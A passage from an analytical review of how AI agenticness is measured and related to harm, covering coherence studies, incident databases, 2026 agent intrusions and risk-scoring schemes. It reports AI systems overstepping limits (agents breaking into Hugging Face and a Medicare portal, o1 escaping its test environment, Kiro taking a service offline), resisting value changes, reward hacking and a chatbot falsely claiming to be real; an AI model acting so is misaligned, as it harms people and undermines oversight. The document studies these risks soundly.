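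The clearest increase came from an artificial task in which small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks ended up closer to the target, but their bias fell faster than their variance, so a larger share of their remaining error came from inconsistency. Hägele and colleagues conclude that networks learn the right goal faster than they learn to pursue it reliably.

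The LessWrong forum post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that coherence stayed the same or increased with model size in most of the experiments. It also argues that the small networks had high bias because they lacked ability, not because they had the wrong goal. A model that almost never makes mistakes could still have an incoherence score close to 1 if its few mistakes varied, so a high score doesn't show that a system is bad at pursuing goals.

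One of the researchers partly agreed, and replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they measured. They had not studied how many errors a model makes, or whether its errors within one attempt fit together. An agent could therefore get a high score for error-incoherence if it spent a whole week carrying out one harmful plan and chose a different plan the following week.

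### Consistent preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They asked 23 language models to choose between two outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked each question several times and in both orders to reduce the effect of the wording.

They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and calculated how often a model should prefer outcome x to outcome y:

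P(x over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

Φ converts the result into a probability. If x's average utility is higher by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time. The better these predictions match a model's choices, the more coherent its preferences are.

The predictions were more accurate for larger models. Larger models also produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle in 25% of groups of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%.

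More capable models also seemed to value some situations because of what they lead to. In 20 two-stage scenarios, the utility that models assigned to the early situations matched the chance of a good ending more closely as the models became more capable. This match disappeared when the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones. When models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

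Two other results concern further dimensions of agenticness. Larger models were more opposed to future changes in their own values, a tendency close to preference rigidity, which *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* includes in its set of dimensions. And when Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or a different amount up to five years later, larger models' answers better fitted a hyperbolic discount curve, on which value falls quickly at first and then slowly. If a reward loses half its value in one year, it keeps about 17% after five years on a hyperbolic curve but 3% with a constant discount factor. The researchers therefore think larger models give considerable weight to the distant future.

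These results suggest that several properties rise together with capability, but they are based on models' answers to questions about hypothetical choices. A model could give consistent answers and still not act on them. The models differ in age and training as well as size, so the study can't show that capability itself makes preferences more coherent.

### Do the two studies conflict?

The two studies mostly measure different things. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether a model's choices between outcomes fit a single ranking. Hägele and colleagues tested whether a model makes the same mistakes each time it attempts a task. A beginner at chess consistently prefers winning to losing but loses in different ways. An AI model could likewise have stable preferences and carry out long tasks erratically.

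Suppose a model answers the same question ten times, choosing A seven times and B three times. Mazeika and colleagues would record a moderate preference for A. Error-incoherence would be 0.7 if A is the correct answer and 0.3 if B is, so measuring it requires a correct answer, which preferences don't have.

The two studies overlap in one area. When Hägele and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it switched between two answers in almost every run, which isn't a stable preference. However, they chose this example because its variance was among the highest in their data. To test whether the findings conflict, someone could give the same models both kinds of question, first with one-letter answers and then after long reasoning. If preference cycles became common after long reasoning, the coherence that Mazeika and colleagues found would be less relevant to agents on long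 jobs.

For a profile, neither study can replace a measure of goal-directedness that adjusts for ability, such as the one Everitt and colleagues used. But both studies show that "coherence" is too vague to be a single dimension.

### Whether useful tools become agents

The most influential claims about agenticness are causal. Gwern argues that AI systems that only give advice will be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than systems that act on their own. This argument involves two causes working in opposite directions.

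Acting can make a system more capable. A diagnostic program that can order another blood test often reaches a better answer than one that has only the results it is given. Gwern generalises this by arguing that every problem is a reinforcement learning problem. Capability can also lead to more autonomy, because once a system makes good decisions, waiting for a person to approve them costs money.

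The evidence for the first cause is mixed. Language models gained much of their ability by predicting existing text, before anyone gave them tools, but reinforcement learning has since improved them. In Hägele and colleagues' data, Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on gained more from extra size than versions with it switched off. The comparison isn't clean, because the versions with it switched off answered without writing out any reasoning.

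The second cause fits the finding that experienced users of Claude Code let it act without approval more often than less experienced users do, but that finding compares users, not models.

*Tools want to become agents* describes another way a tool could become an agent. Suppose someone asks an AI tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources they have. Those resources include the AI itself, so the best plan may be to let it act. The tool can recommend this simply by answering the question accurately, without any desire for independence, and the person can still reject the plan.

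*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book about the dangers of advanced AI, makes the stronger claim that training causes systems to become more driven whether or not anybody wants this. It mentions that OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. That shows initiative, but a single incident can't show that drive increases with effectiveness.

Hägele and colleagues doubt that AI systems will reliably pursue goals unless considerable effort goes into making them do so. They argue that almost none of the possible systems that change over time optimise a fixed goal. The LessWrong critique replies that almost none of them produce grammatical English either, yet training reliably produces ones that do. It adds that AI companies are already making a considerable effort to build systems that solve hard problems over long periods. The reply seems right, because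 the rarity of a property among all possible systems is weak evidence of what deliberate training will produce.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that very capable AI could consist of many services rather than a single agent with broad goals. *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers a bounded result with bounded resources in bounded time. To design a bridge, for example, one service could propose designs, another could calculate the loads and a third could estimate the cost. Each would stop when it finished, and people would choose among the results. The services could become far better than human engineers without any of them having the goal of building a bridge.

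Drexler argues that agency is optional, and *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated". Gwern argues that people will choose agency. Both could be right, in which case AI systems could be highly capable without being highly agentic, but few would be.

Drexler's separation has become harder to maintain since 2019. Companies now build many services from one general model, so a developer can turn a bounded service into an open-ended agent by changing its scaffold. A single change can also affect several dimensions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect that access to outside knowledge can raise a system's goal complexity and that better reasoning can raise its autonomy.

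### A study that could settle the question

To find out which dimensions correlate, researchers could draw a random sample of 100 or more deployed systems, all released within about six months so that progress over time doesn't create the correlations. With 100 systems, the confidence interval for a correlation of 0.63 would shrink to about 0.50 to 0.74. Each dimension should have its own raters, who score it without seeing the other scores and use behavioural tests where these exist.

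They would also have to measure how reliable the scores are, because errors in scoring hide correlations:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other)

If two dimensions have a true correlation of 0.8 and each score has a reliability of 0.6, researchers will observe a correlation of only 0.48 and might wrongly conclude that the dimensions are largely separate.

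To test whether one property causes another to rise, researchers would have to change one property at a time. A company could randomly assign 500 users to a stronger model and another 500 to a weaker one, with the same default permissions. If 45% of the first group and 30% of the second later turned on automatic approval, the stronger model would have raised the share of users granting that autonomy by about 15 percentage points.

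Testing the claim that training makes models more driven requires a different experiment. A developer could train copies of one model with the same amount of computing power, some on tasks with ten steps and others on tasks with 200. It could then test all the copies on unfamiliar tasks that include something tempting but irrelevant, like the useless key in the grid experiment. If the copies trained on long tasks worked harder on assigned goals but ignored the temptation, training would have increased their effort without giving them goals of their own.

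Researchers could test Gwern's argument against Drexler's by giving the same projects to a single open-ended agent and to a chain of bounded services built from the same model, with a person choosing the goal at each stage. They would compare quality, cost and time on projects lasting from an hour to a month. If the services matched the agent even on the longest projects, companies would have little reason to give agents broad goals. If the agent's advantage grew as projects got longer, that would support Gwern's argument.

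## Checking the profile against actual harms

A profile helps people assess risk only if systems with higher scores cause more harm, or a different kind of harm. Chan and colleagues predicted that increasingly agentic systems would cause a different kind, which spreads through society, appears late and leaves people with less collective control. They also warned that it would be harder to hold anyone accountable. They called for ways to measure agency so that researchers could study when agency causes harm and when it is only correlated with harm.

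### Why agentic systems might cause different harms

The argument begins with companies' financial incentive to give more work to systems that act with less human direction, including work that affects many people. A system that needs less human help is cheaper to run, and one that chooses its own method can find solutions that people would miss.

The possible harms depend on the dimension. Chan and colleagues link only some of them to a particular dimension, so part of the table is a reconstruction of their reasoning.

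| Harm | How it could arise | Main dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic and delayed harm | Many small decisions serve one measure for a long time, and their effects add up | Long-term planning |
| Collective disempowerment | People hand over decisions and stop taking part in them | Directness of impact |
| Reward hacking | The system scores well in a way its designers didn't want | Goal-directedness |
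| Unclear responsibility | The system chooses a harmful method that nobody specified | Underspecification |

Suppose a video app can show a user one of two videos. The first keeps them watching for 10 minutes today and has no later effect. The second keeps them watching for 6 minutes but interests them in a topic that adds a minute of viewing a day for the next 30 days. A system that maximizes only today's viewing shows the first, while one that maximizes viewing over the whole month shows the second, for a total of 36 minutes. The latter system gains viewing time by changing what the user wants, although nobody told it to, and no single recommendation looks important enough to investigate.

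Collective disempowerment can also happen gradually. A city might let one system set parking charges, another schedule inspections and another decide which tax returns to check. No single step seems worth a public debate, but residents could end up with little say in how the city runs. Officials may be able to explain each decision but not the plan behind a long series of them. Chan and colleagues argue that people can't govern themselves without understanding the reasons for decisions. They also expect power to concentrate in the companies that build the systems, because larger models need more money and computing power.

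One example of reward hacking is a program that learned to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It drove in circles collecting points and never finished the race. A more capable program is better at finding such shortcuts, so the problem may get worse as systems improve.

Responsibility becomes unclear because the developer never specified the harmful method and the user may never have seen it. Chan and colleagues insist that people are still responsible, and compare them to employers who are liable for hiring carelessly.

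They claim that more agency makes diffuse and long-term harm more likely or more severe. They accept that simpler automated decisions, such as those in hiring and policing, already cause such harm. Their claim is therefore harder to test than a claim that only agentic systems cause it.

### Does risk rise with autonomy?

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) makes the simpler claim that risk to people rises as users give up control. All four researchers worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into the following year.

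The scale has five levels, based on how much of a program the model controls. At the lowest level, the program only prints the model's output. At the next three levels, the model chooses between paths in the program, then picks a tool and its inputs, then decides whether to continue with another step. At the highest level, the model writes and runs new code.

Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about agents from research, marketing, industry surveys and news reports. They sorted these by the values involved, such as accuracy and efficiency, and considered how each changes from level to level. Inaccuracy gets worse at higher levels, because a multi-step agent's mistake can lead to further mistakes, whereas a chatbot's mistake produces a false sentence. Assistiveness has benefits and risks, because an agent that needs less guidance can help a blind person get around but can also replace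 employees.

This argument is based on reasoning rather than a count of harms, and it depends on how well people use the control they keep. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions a day and gets 10 wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of the mistakes lets two through, so removing the reviewer makes the daily number of mistakes five times as high. A reviewer who catches 10% lets nine through, so removing them adds only one mistake a day. But if the first reviewer also wrongly overrules 2% of the 990 correct decisions, they add about 20 mistakes, which brings the total to about 22, compared with 10 for the agent alone.

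Part of the conclusion also comes from the definition. Mitchell and colleagues define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". By that definition, the agent's owners can't reliably limit what it does, which is a good reason not to build it. But a coding agent that runs its own code on a sealed computer also reaches the top of their scale, and the argument against building that one is much weaker.

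### Diffuse harm from simple systems

Recommender systems are the clearest evidence that diffuse harm doesn't require much autonomy. They rank posts or videos, and users decide what to open. Researchers have suspected them of contributing to political polarisation, false news and poor mental health, though Chan and colleagues say the evidence for many of these effects is mixed. They also say many of the suspected algorithms were not trained to act over long periods.

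If recommenders did cause these harms, their reach probably mattered more than their planning. Facebook had almost three billion users in 2023, so a change that made one user in a thousand worse off would have hurt about three million people. None of Chan and colleagues' four dimensions measures how many people a system reaches, so a recommender could score low on all four and still do more damage than a highly agentic system with 50 users.

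Chan and colleagues could reply that planning makes a recommender more harmful. Major platforms had started using reinforcement learning to optimise engagement over longer periods, which can reward a system for changing its users' preferences. A platform could test this by randomly assigning users to the older or newer kind of recommender, then comparing how much the two groups' interests and wellbeing changed over a year.

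Similarly, Chan and colleagues cite evidence from 2022 that one rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. Each suggested rent affects one flat, but if many landlords use the same program, its suggestions can shift rents across a whole market.

A simple program can also do sudden harm. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, and recovered most of the loss within minutes. That September, the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, reported that a large investor's program had helped to set off the fall. It had sold 75,000 futures contracts at a pace tied to trading volume, without regard to price. In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with using fake orders to manipulate the market,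 and said he had contributed to the crash. People still disagree about how much he contributed.

The selling program in the flash crash followed a fixed rule, so it would score low on planning, underspecification and generality. It would score high on directness of impact because its trades took effect without anyone's approval. The crash is therefore evidence for recording directness separately instead of adding up the dimensions, since the low scores would hide the high score on the dimension that mattered.

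### Two intrusions in 2026

The agents behind two intrusions in 2026 would score much higher. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used a shared channel and about 700 of them took part in the intrusion.

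In the other intrusion, on 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

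OpenAI had logged the access by 12 August, 55 days after it happened, but did not email the government until 10 September, another 29 days later, according to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay and said investigators would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion.

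OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its agents a week after it ended, while the Australian government waited 84 days to hear about the intrusion into its portal. The difference seems to have depended mostly on who noticed and how quickly the company reported it. Hugging Face had noticed and disclosed the attack by 16 July, but the Australian government hadn't noticed the intrusion. None of the usual dimensions of agenticness covers either factor. Even 84 days is short compared with the time it took to trace the flash crash, probably because the developer had records of what its agents did. These cases don't support the idea that harm is always harder to trace in more agentic systems.

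Developers can make tracing harder or easier. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that only seven of 30 widely used agents publish the stable identifiers that a website needs to recognise them. Six use identifiers resembling those of the Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically, which lets a website verify where they came from.

The Medicare case also supports recording the stakes separately, because the same agent could have done far more harm on a portal that held patients' names and diagnoses.

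### Whom people hold responsible

Tracing an action to a system doesn't settle who caused the harm. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) studied how ordinary people decide this. In five online experiments, British and American participants read a story in which someone loses money after an AI system hacks bank accounts. They rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the loss, how much blame it deserved and whether it could have foreseen the result.

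In the first experiment, 50 people read that a user asked the AI to make money and the AI chose to do so by hacking. On average, they rated the AI 80 and the user 42 for causing the loss. The effect size was 0.78, meaning the average gap between the two ratings was 0.78 times the standard deviation of the gaps.

The second experiment varied how much the AI decided. Carro and Lagnado say they recruited 159 participants, but their three groups add up to 162.

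| What the AI decides | Cause: AI | Cause: user | Effect size | Blame: AI | Blame: user | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the user tells it to hack accounts | 62 | 82 | 0.52 | 47 | 87 | 0.96 |
| The method | 80 | 51 | 0.69 | 74 | 50 | 0.48 |
| The goal and the method | 78 | 48 | 0.58 | 73 | 49 | 0.44 |

Participants held the AI more responsible, and the user less, when the AI chose the method instead of the user. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made no significant difference. If that holds more widely, one increase in autonomy can affect public opinion a lot and the next hardly at all.

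However, the experiment changed more than the AI's autonomy. The user is a criminal in the first story and has an innocent aim in the second, so participants may have responded to the user's intentions. A cleaner comparison would keep the user's aim criminal and vary only whether the user or the AI chooses the method. The AI also desires power in the third story but not in the second.

A third experiment, with 160 people, reversed the roles. When an AI told a human to make money and the human chose to hack accounts, participants gave the human a causal rating above 90 and the AI one below 30. They also held the human more responsible when the AI had specified the hacking. People seem to expect a human, more than a machine, to refuse a bad instruction.

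Participants rated the user as less of a cause when the story included other parties. In the fourth experiment, the story added the AI's developer, which either ignored a worrying safety test or never ran one. Participants considered the developer a major cause in both versions. Ratings of the AI barely changed, but the user's fell, especially when the AI had chosen the method. In the fifth, Carro and Lagnado divided the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the AI chose the method, the user's causal rating was 25, compared with 51 when the story described a single AI, although the user made the same request in both stories.

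These are opinions about one imaginary crime, from people who had nothing at stake. They suggest that a company could change how people assign blame just by describing its product as one system or as several parts. An incident report should therefore describe every party's decisions before identifying a cause.

### What incident records show

Individual cases can refute a claim that a harm never happens, but checking whether harm rises with autonomy requires a larger set of cases. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, analysed 695 incidents from two public databases. They classified 453 as low autonomy, where the user was involved in each contribution the system made, and 242 as high autonomy, where the system took the lead. The two coders agreed closely on this classification (kappa = 0.95).

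The study found 12 kinds of failure, all of which occurred at both levels. The table shows five of them, with percentages calculated from the study's counts. One incident can involve several failures.

| Failure | Low-autonomy incidents | High-autonomy incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Users couldn't tell where information came from | 41% | 17% |
| The system went beyond what the user asked for | 38% | 38% |
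| Users didn't know they were dealing with an AI, or what its role was | 14% | 10% |
| Users couldn't easily stop or redirect the system | 10% | 15% |
| Users couldn't see what the system was doing | 4% | 8% |

Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from such differences, because the databases contain only reported incidents. They did find that the same failure takes a different form as autonomy rises. For example, an image program and a shopping agent both exceeded their instructions. When a student asked the image program for a more professional photo, it lightened her skin, but she could discard the picture. When a journalist asked the shopping agent only to find cheap eggs, it bought a dozen, so the journalist had already paid about $31.

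High autonomy also affected people who had never used the system. Amazon's coding agent Kiro took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours while fixing a bug. This fits Chan and colleagues' expectation that people nobody had considered would be harmed.

The records don't show that high-autonomy incidents are always worse than low-autonomy ones. In one low-autonomy incident, a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment died while travelling to meet a chatbot that had told him it was real. A high-autonomy incident destroyed about 15 years of family photographs. Deaths occurred at both levels, including that of a Tesla driver who had come to rely on Autopilot.

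Wang and colleagues' search also missed many incidents. They checked 280 of the 2,775 records it had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 228 in total, a third as many as it found. All 23 fitted the existing kinds of failure, so the list of kinds is more reliable than the incident counts.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing autonomy with harm. It has 487 records from 2022 to 2026, of which 336 describe something that a generative AI system did. Some records involve actual harm, while others only show that harm is possible. The last column of the table gives the share that came from real attacks, attempted attacks and unprovoked failures rather than vulnerability reports and research demonstrations.

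| Autonomy | Records | Actual harm | Real attacks, attempts and failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 8% | 8% |
| Asks for approval | 25 | 8% | 8% |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 24% | 31% |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 54% | 56% |

Harm in the registry rises steeply with autonomy, but this may be mainly because researchers publish many demonstrations on assistants and few on fully autonomous systems. The last two columns are nearly the same. Across all levels, 78 of the 94 attacks, attempts and failures involved actual harm, compared with three of the 242 vulnerability reports and demonstrations.

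To adjust for this, Kumar and colleagues calculated what the shares would be if every level had the same mix of sources as the full registry. The adjusted shares were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, with no clear trend. The 41% for systems that ask for approval depends heavily on two categories with only one or two records each, so it could easily be wrong.

The adjustment could also hide a real effect. If fully autonomous systems cause more accidents because nobody stops them, a registry will contain more of their accidents, and giving every level the same share of accidents removes that difference. Kumar and colleagues therefore don't treat the adjusted figures as a causal estimate.

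Nobody can tell which explanation is right without knowing how many systems of each kind are in use. Suppose there were 30 harmful incidents among 1,000 fully autonomous systems and six among 100 assistants. The autonomous systems would account for five times as many incidents, but each would be half as likely to have one. Kumar and colleagues also assigned autonomy levels after the events, so raters could see how each case had ended. Their employer sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest that they disclose.

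### Using a profile to choose which agents to study

The largest practical use of a profile so far is probably the selection of systems for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. Staufer and colleagues started with 95 candidates and kept 30. Each had to meet requirements for importance and availability, as well as minimums for autonomy, goal complexity, interaction with its environment and generality. For goal complexity, for example, an agent had to make at least three tool calls reliably without help. Staufer and colleagues based these four dimensions on work by Chan and colleagues, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, and Feng and colleagues.

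The index used the profile as a filter, then recorded 45 facts about each agent from public sources. It used Feng and colleagues' levels of autonomy, where level 1 means the user directs the work and level 5 means the user only watches.

| Type | Agents | Autonomy level | Safety information missing | Agents with known incidents or security concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | 1–3 | 44% | 3 |
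| Browser | 5 | 4–5 | 60% | 2 |
| Enterprise, once deployed | 13 | 3–5 | 66% | 3 |

Agents with more autonomy tended to come with less safety information. The AI Agent Index (2025) website reports that only four of the 13 agents with the highest autonomy disclose any safety evaluation of the agent itself. A buyer or regulator can use this to see where to ask for more evidence. It doesn't show that those agents are more dangerous, since a company may run tests without publishing them.

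Staufer and colleagues say that documented security incidents concentrate in browser agents. Two of the five browser agents had known incidents or concerns, compared with six of the other 25 agents. But if the eight affected agents were spread at random, at least two would be browser agents about 40% of the time, so the difference is weak evidence that browser agents are riskier. Popular products also attract more security researchers, who find more problems.

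Another difficulty is that the index contains only fairly agentic systems, so it can't show whether they cause more harm than less agentic ones. Similarly, height matters in basketball, but it may not predict who scores most within a professional team, because everyone on the team is already tall. Comparing the two groups of systems would require the same information about those the filter excluded.

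Other uses are smaller or don't measure harm. ExxonMobil rated two of its systems to set their permissions, and most published profiles are illustrations. Anthropic's ratings of tool calls compare autonomy with risk, but the risk scores are a model's judgments rather than records of damage.

### Predicting incidents in advance

No published study seems to have scored a group of systems first and then checked which ones had incidents. A company may have done this privately. Without such a test, there is no good evidence that a profile can predict incidents, although several dimensions help explain past ones.

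Researchers can't fill this gap by scoring old incidents, because the reports leave out too much. In the registry, the field for an agent's access to tools is blank in all 487 records, and few sources indicate whether anyone could reverse the damage. Wang and colleagues had to use only two levels of autonomy because reports rarely describe approval rules or background activity. To fill the gap, someone would have to record each system's profile at deployment.

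Suppose an insurer profiled 1,000 agents on 1 January and put the 100 with the highest scores in a high-risk group. By the end of the year, 20 agents in that group (20%) and 30 of the other 900 (about 3%) had caused a harmful incident. The insurer would have identified the riskier agents quite well from their profiles.

The insurer should also compare the profile with simpler methods. If the 100 agents with the most users included 18 of the 50 that caused harm, the profile would have found only two more than a count of users, which is much easier to obtain. The profile might still be worth producing if it found different harmful agents, or if the insurer could use it to decide what to change, such as an agent's permission to delete files.

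## Turning a profile into a risk score or legal threshold

A regulator deciding whether to approve an agent needs one answer, but a profile gives four or twelve scores. Several rules can turn these scores into one answer, but they give different results even for the four systems that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored.

### Ways to combine the scores

A weighted sum multiplies each score by the importance of its dimension and adds the results. A product multiplies the scores together. A regulator could also look only at a system's highest score, or flag a system only if it reaches a minimum score on every dimension.

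| Rule | AlphaGo | ChatGPT-3.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, equal weights | 7 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| Sum, generality counted three times | 9 | 16 | 19 | 18 |
| Product | 6 | 36 | 108 | 128 |
| Highest single score | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| At least 3 on every dimension | No | No | Yes | No |

Waymo leads by a point with equal weights, and Claude leads by a point if generality gets triple weight. Both choices are reasonable. Extra weight on generality makes sense for someone worried about failures that spread from one industry to another, but there is little reason for it if the worry is road deaths. The weights are a policy decision, so the people responsible for the policy should choose them, preferably before they see any scores. They can also change the weights by accident if they include two dimensions that rise together, because that counts the same thing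 twice.

Multiplying the scores lets one low score pull down the whole result. AlphaGo's sum is half of Waymo's, but its product is less than a twentieth of Waymo's. Multiplication suits a risk that arises only when several conditions are present together, but a single zero makes the whole product zero, however high the other scores are. Tripling a dimension's scores to give it more weight doesn't change the ranking, because it triples every system's product.

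Requiring a minimum score of 3 on every dimension gives the strangest result. Only Claude meets that minimum, so a regulator using this rule would exempt the driverless car because it can only drive.

Adding scores also treats ordinal levels as evenly spaced. Scoring level 3 as 3.5 on every dimension would keep the levels in order but put Claude ahead of Waymo, 14.5 to 14. Multiplying scores has the same problem. Taking the highest score avoids arithmetic but assumes that a 4 for generality is as serious as a 4 for autonomy. A separate cut-off for each dimension relies only on the order of the levels within that dimension.

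A regulator can therefore write rules about particular levels without combining the scores or deciding which system is more agentic overall. For example, it could require continuous monitoring for systems that score at least 4 on both autonomy and efficacy, incident reports for those that score at least 3 on efficacy, and tests in several fields for those that score at least 3 on generality. Waymo would then need monitoring and incident reports, Claude would need incident reports and the tests, ChatGPT-3.5 would need only the tests, and AlphaGo would need none of these.

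### OWASP's score for security flaws

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, does add up the dimensions in its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which rates a security flaw in a particular agent. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026, and Spektion, a security company, still listed that version in mid-2026.

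The assessor starts with the flaw's score on CVSS 4.0, a standard 0-to-10 scale for the severity of software flaws, then adds points for the agent's properties. The reasoning is that a flaw exposing a database is bad in a passive reporting tool but worse in an agent that can read the data, interpret it and email it to a competitor.

The uplift depends on ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1:

- acting without human approval
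- the breadth and power of its tools
- taking instructions in ordinary language
- using its surroundings to make decisions
- unpredictability
- how hard its decisions are to trace
- memory
- changing its identity or permissions
- working with other agents
- modifying itself

The formulas are:

uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (factor total / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

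The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has shown how to exploit it, and 0.5 if it is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or no safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. A score is Medium from 4.0, High from 7.0 and Critical from 9.0.

Suppose an online shop has an agent that reads customers' emails and pays refunds of up to £200 without approval. A fraudster can hide instructions in an email, and somebody has shown that this works. Say the flaw has a CVSS score of 5.3. The agent gets 1 for acting without approval and 1 for taking instructions in ordinary language. It gets 0.5 each for its tools, its use of context, its unpredictability, its incomplete logs and its memory, which lasts for one session. The other three factors are 0, so the total is 4.5:

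uplift = (10 − 5.3) × 0.45 × 0.97 = 2.05

AIVSS = (5.3 + 2.05) × 1 = 7.35, which rounds to 7.4 before the intermediate rounding

The shop could lower this score in several ways.

| Version of the agent | Factor total | AIVSS | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.5 | 7.4 | High |
| A person approves every refund | 3.5 | 6.9 | Medium |
| No memory, and complete logs | 3.5 | 6.9 | Medium |
| Original, with safeguards rated strong | 4.5 | 4.9 | Medium |

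Human approval lowers the score by the same amount as deleting the memory and keeping better logs. But an agent with no memory and perfect logs can still send money to a fraudster, and the logs would only help the shop find out afterwards.

The mitigation factor matters even more because it multiplies the whole score. The factor for strong safeguards is 0.67, so a flaw with strong safeguards can never score above 6.7, and every Critical flaw becomes Medium. OWASP describes the CVSS score as a floor for the risk, but in one of its own examples, an agent with a CVSS score of 9.4, strong safeguards would lower the AIVSS score from 9.9 to 6.6. OWASP calls the 0.67 value provisional and requires evidence that safeguards work before an assessor can rate them strong.

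Without safeguards, the AIVSS formula clusters scores near the top. In OWASP's ten worked examples, the CVSS scores run from 2.1 to 9.4 and cover all four bands, from Low to Critical. The AIVSS scores run from 7.1 to 10.0, with three High and seven Critical. If most serious flaws in agents end up in the top band, the band won't help a company decide which to fix first.

The example that starts at 2.1 shows how the score can be useful. An attacker gradually changes the goals of an online assistant, which then gives inaccurate answers. The flaw is minor by itself, and the agent's properties account for 5.0 of the 7.1 points. In such cases, OWASP advises restricting the agent rather than concentrating on the flaw. Cutting the factor total from 6.5 to 3 would lower the score to 4.4. An engineer could also reach the conclusion that the agent needs restricting from the list of factors alone.

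OWASP acknowledges that its scores are ordinal. It tells assessors not to average them across flaws and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent. But its formula adds ten ordinal factors and multiplies the result, so the warning about averages also applies to the factors within each score. OWASP is also working on a decision-tree method, in which an assessor answers a series of questions to reach a recommended action. That method seems better suited to ordinal data.

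### Tiers based on the highest score

In the TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC), published by Liu and colleagues in July 2026, an assessor scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, authority to act, reversibility, memory and the sensitivity of its data. ARC does not add these scores together. The assessor also picks one of the five levels of autonomy based on the user's role.

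| Tier | Rule | Examples of controls |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Every dimension scores 1 and the average is below 1.5 | Documentation, audit logs |
| Medium | The highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5 | Limits on behaviour, a kill switch |
| High | Any dimension scores 3, or the user only observes | Outside validation, reports to regulators |

A borderline agent also moves from Low to Medium if its user acts as a consultant or approver. Liu and colleagues say the average helps separate Low from Medium, but under these rules it never changes the tier. An average of 1.5 requires at least one score of 2 or 3, which already rules out Low.

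They argue that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one. In their example, a system that gives advice based on regulated data averages only 1.42 but is in the High tier because it scores 3 for data sensitivity. The refund agent would also be in the High tier if its assessor gave it 3 for its authority to carry out transactions, and better logs wouldn't lower its tier.

The drawback is that few agents get a low rating. Of the seven typical agents that Liu and colleagues scored, four are High, three are Medium and none are Low. Even a tool that only suggests code to a programmer is Medium, because it remembers the session and may see confidential code. Adding dimensions makes this worse. If an agent had a 10% chance of scoring 3 on each dimension, and the dimensions were independent, its chance of being High would be 34% with four dimensions and 72% with twelve.

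The tier can also depend on a single score. Liu and colleagues say transaction agents can carry out payments, and under their rubric an agent with full authority to execute transactions scores 3 for authority to act. Yet they give their typical transaction agent a 1, the score for agents that only read or advise. This puts it in the Medium tier, below the system that gives advice. Correcting that one score would move it to High. They accept that different assessors may reach different results and describe the scores as illustrations rather than assessments of real products.

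They also consider the objection that strict tiers discourage useful products, such as the software NHS doctors use to turn spoken consultations into notes. They reply that early warnings help developers build safeguards in time. Whether that works depends on what the High tier requires. Outside validation might be reasonable for a hospital system but out of reach for a small firm whose chatbot scores 3 only for long-term memory.

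### Autonomy certificates

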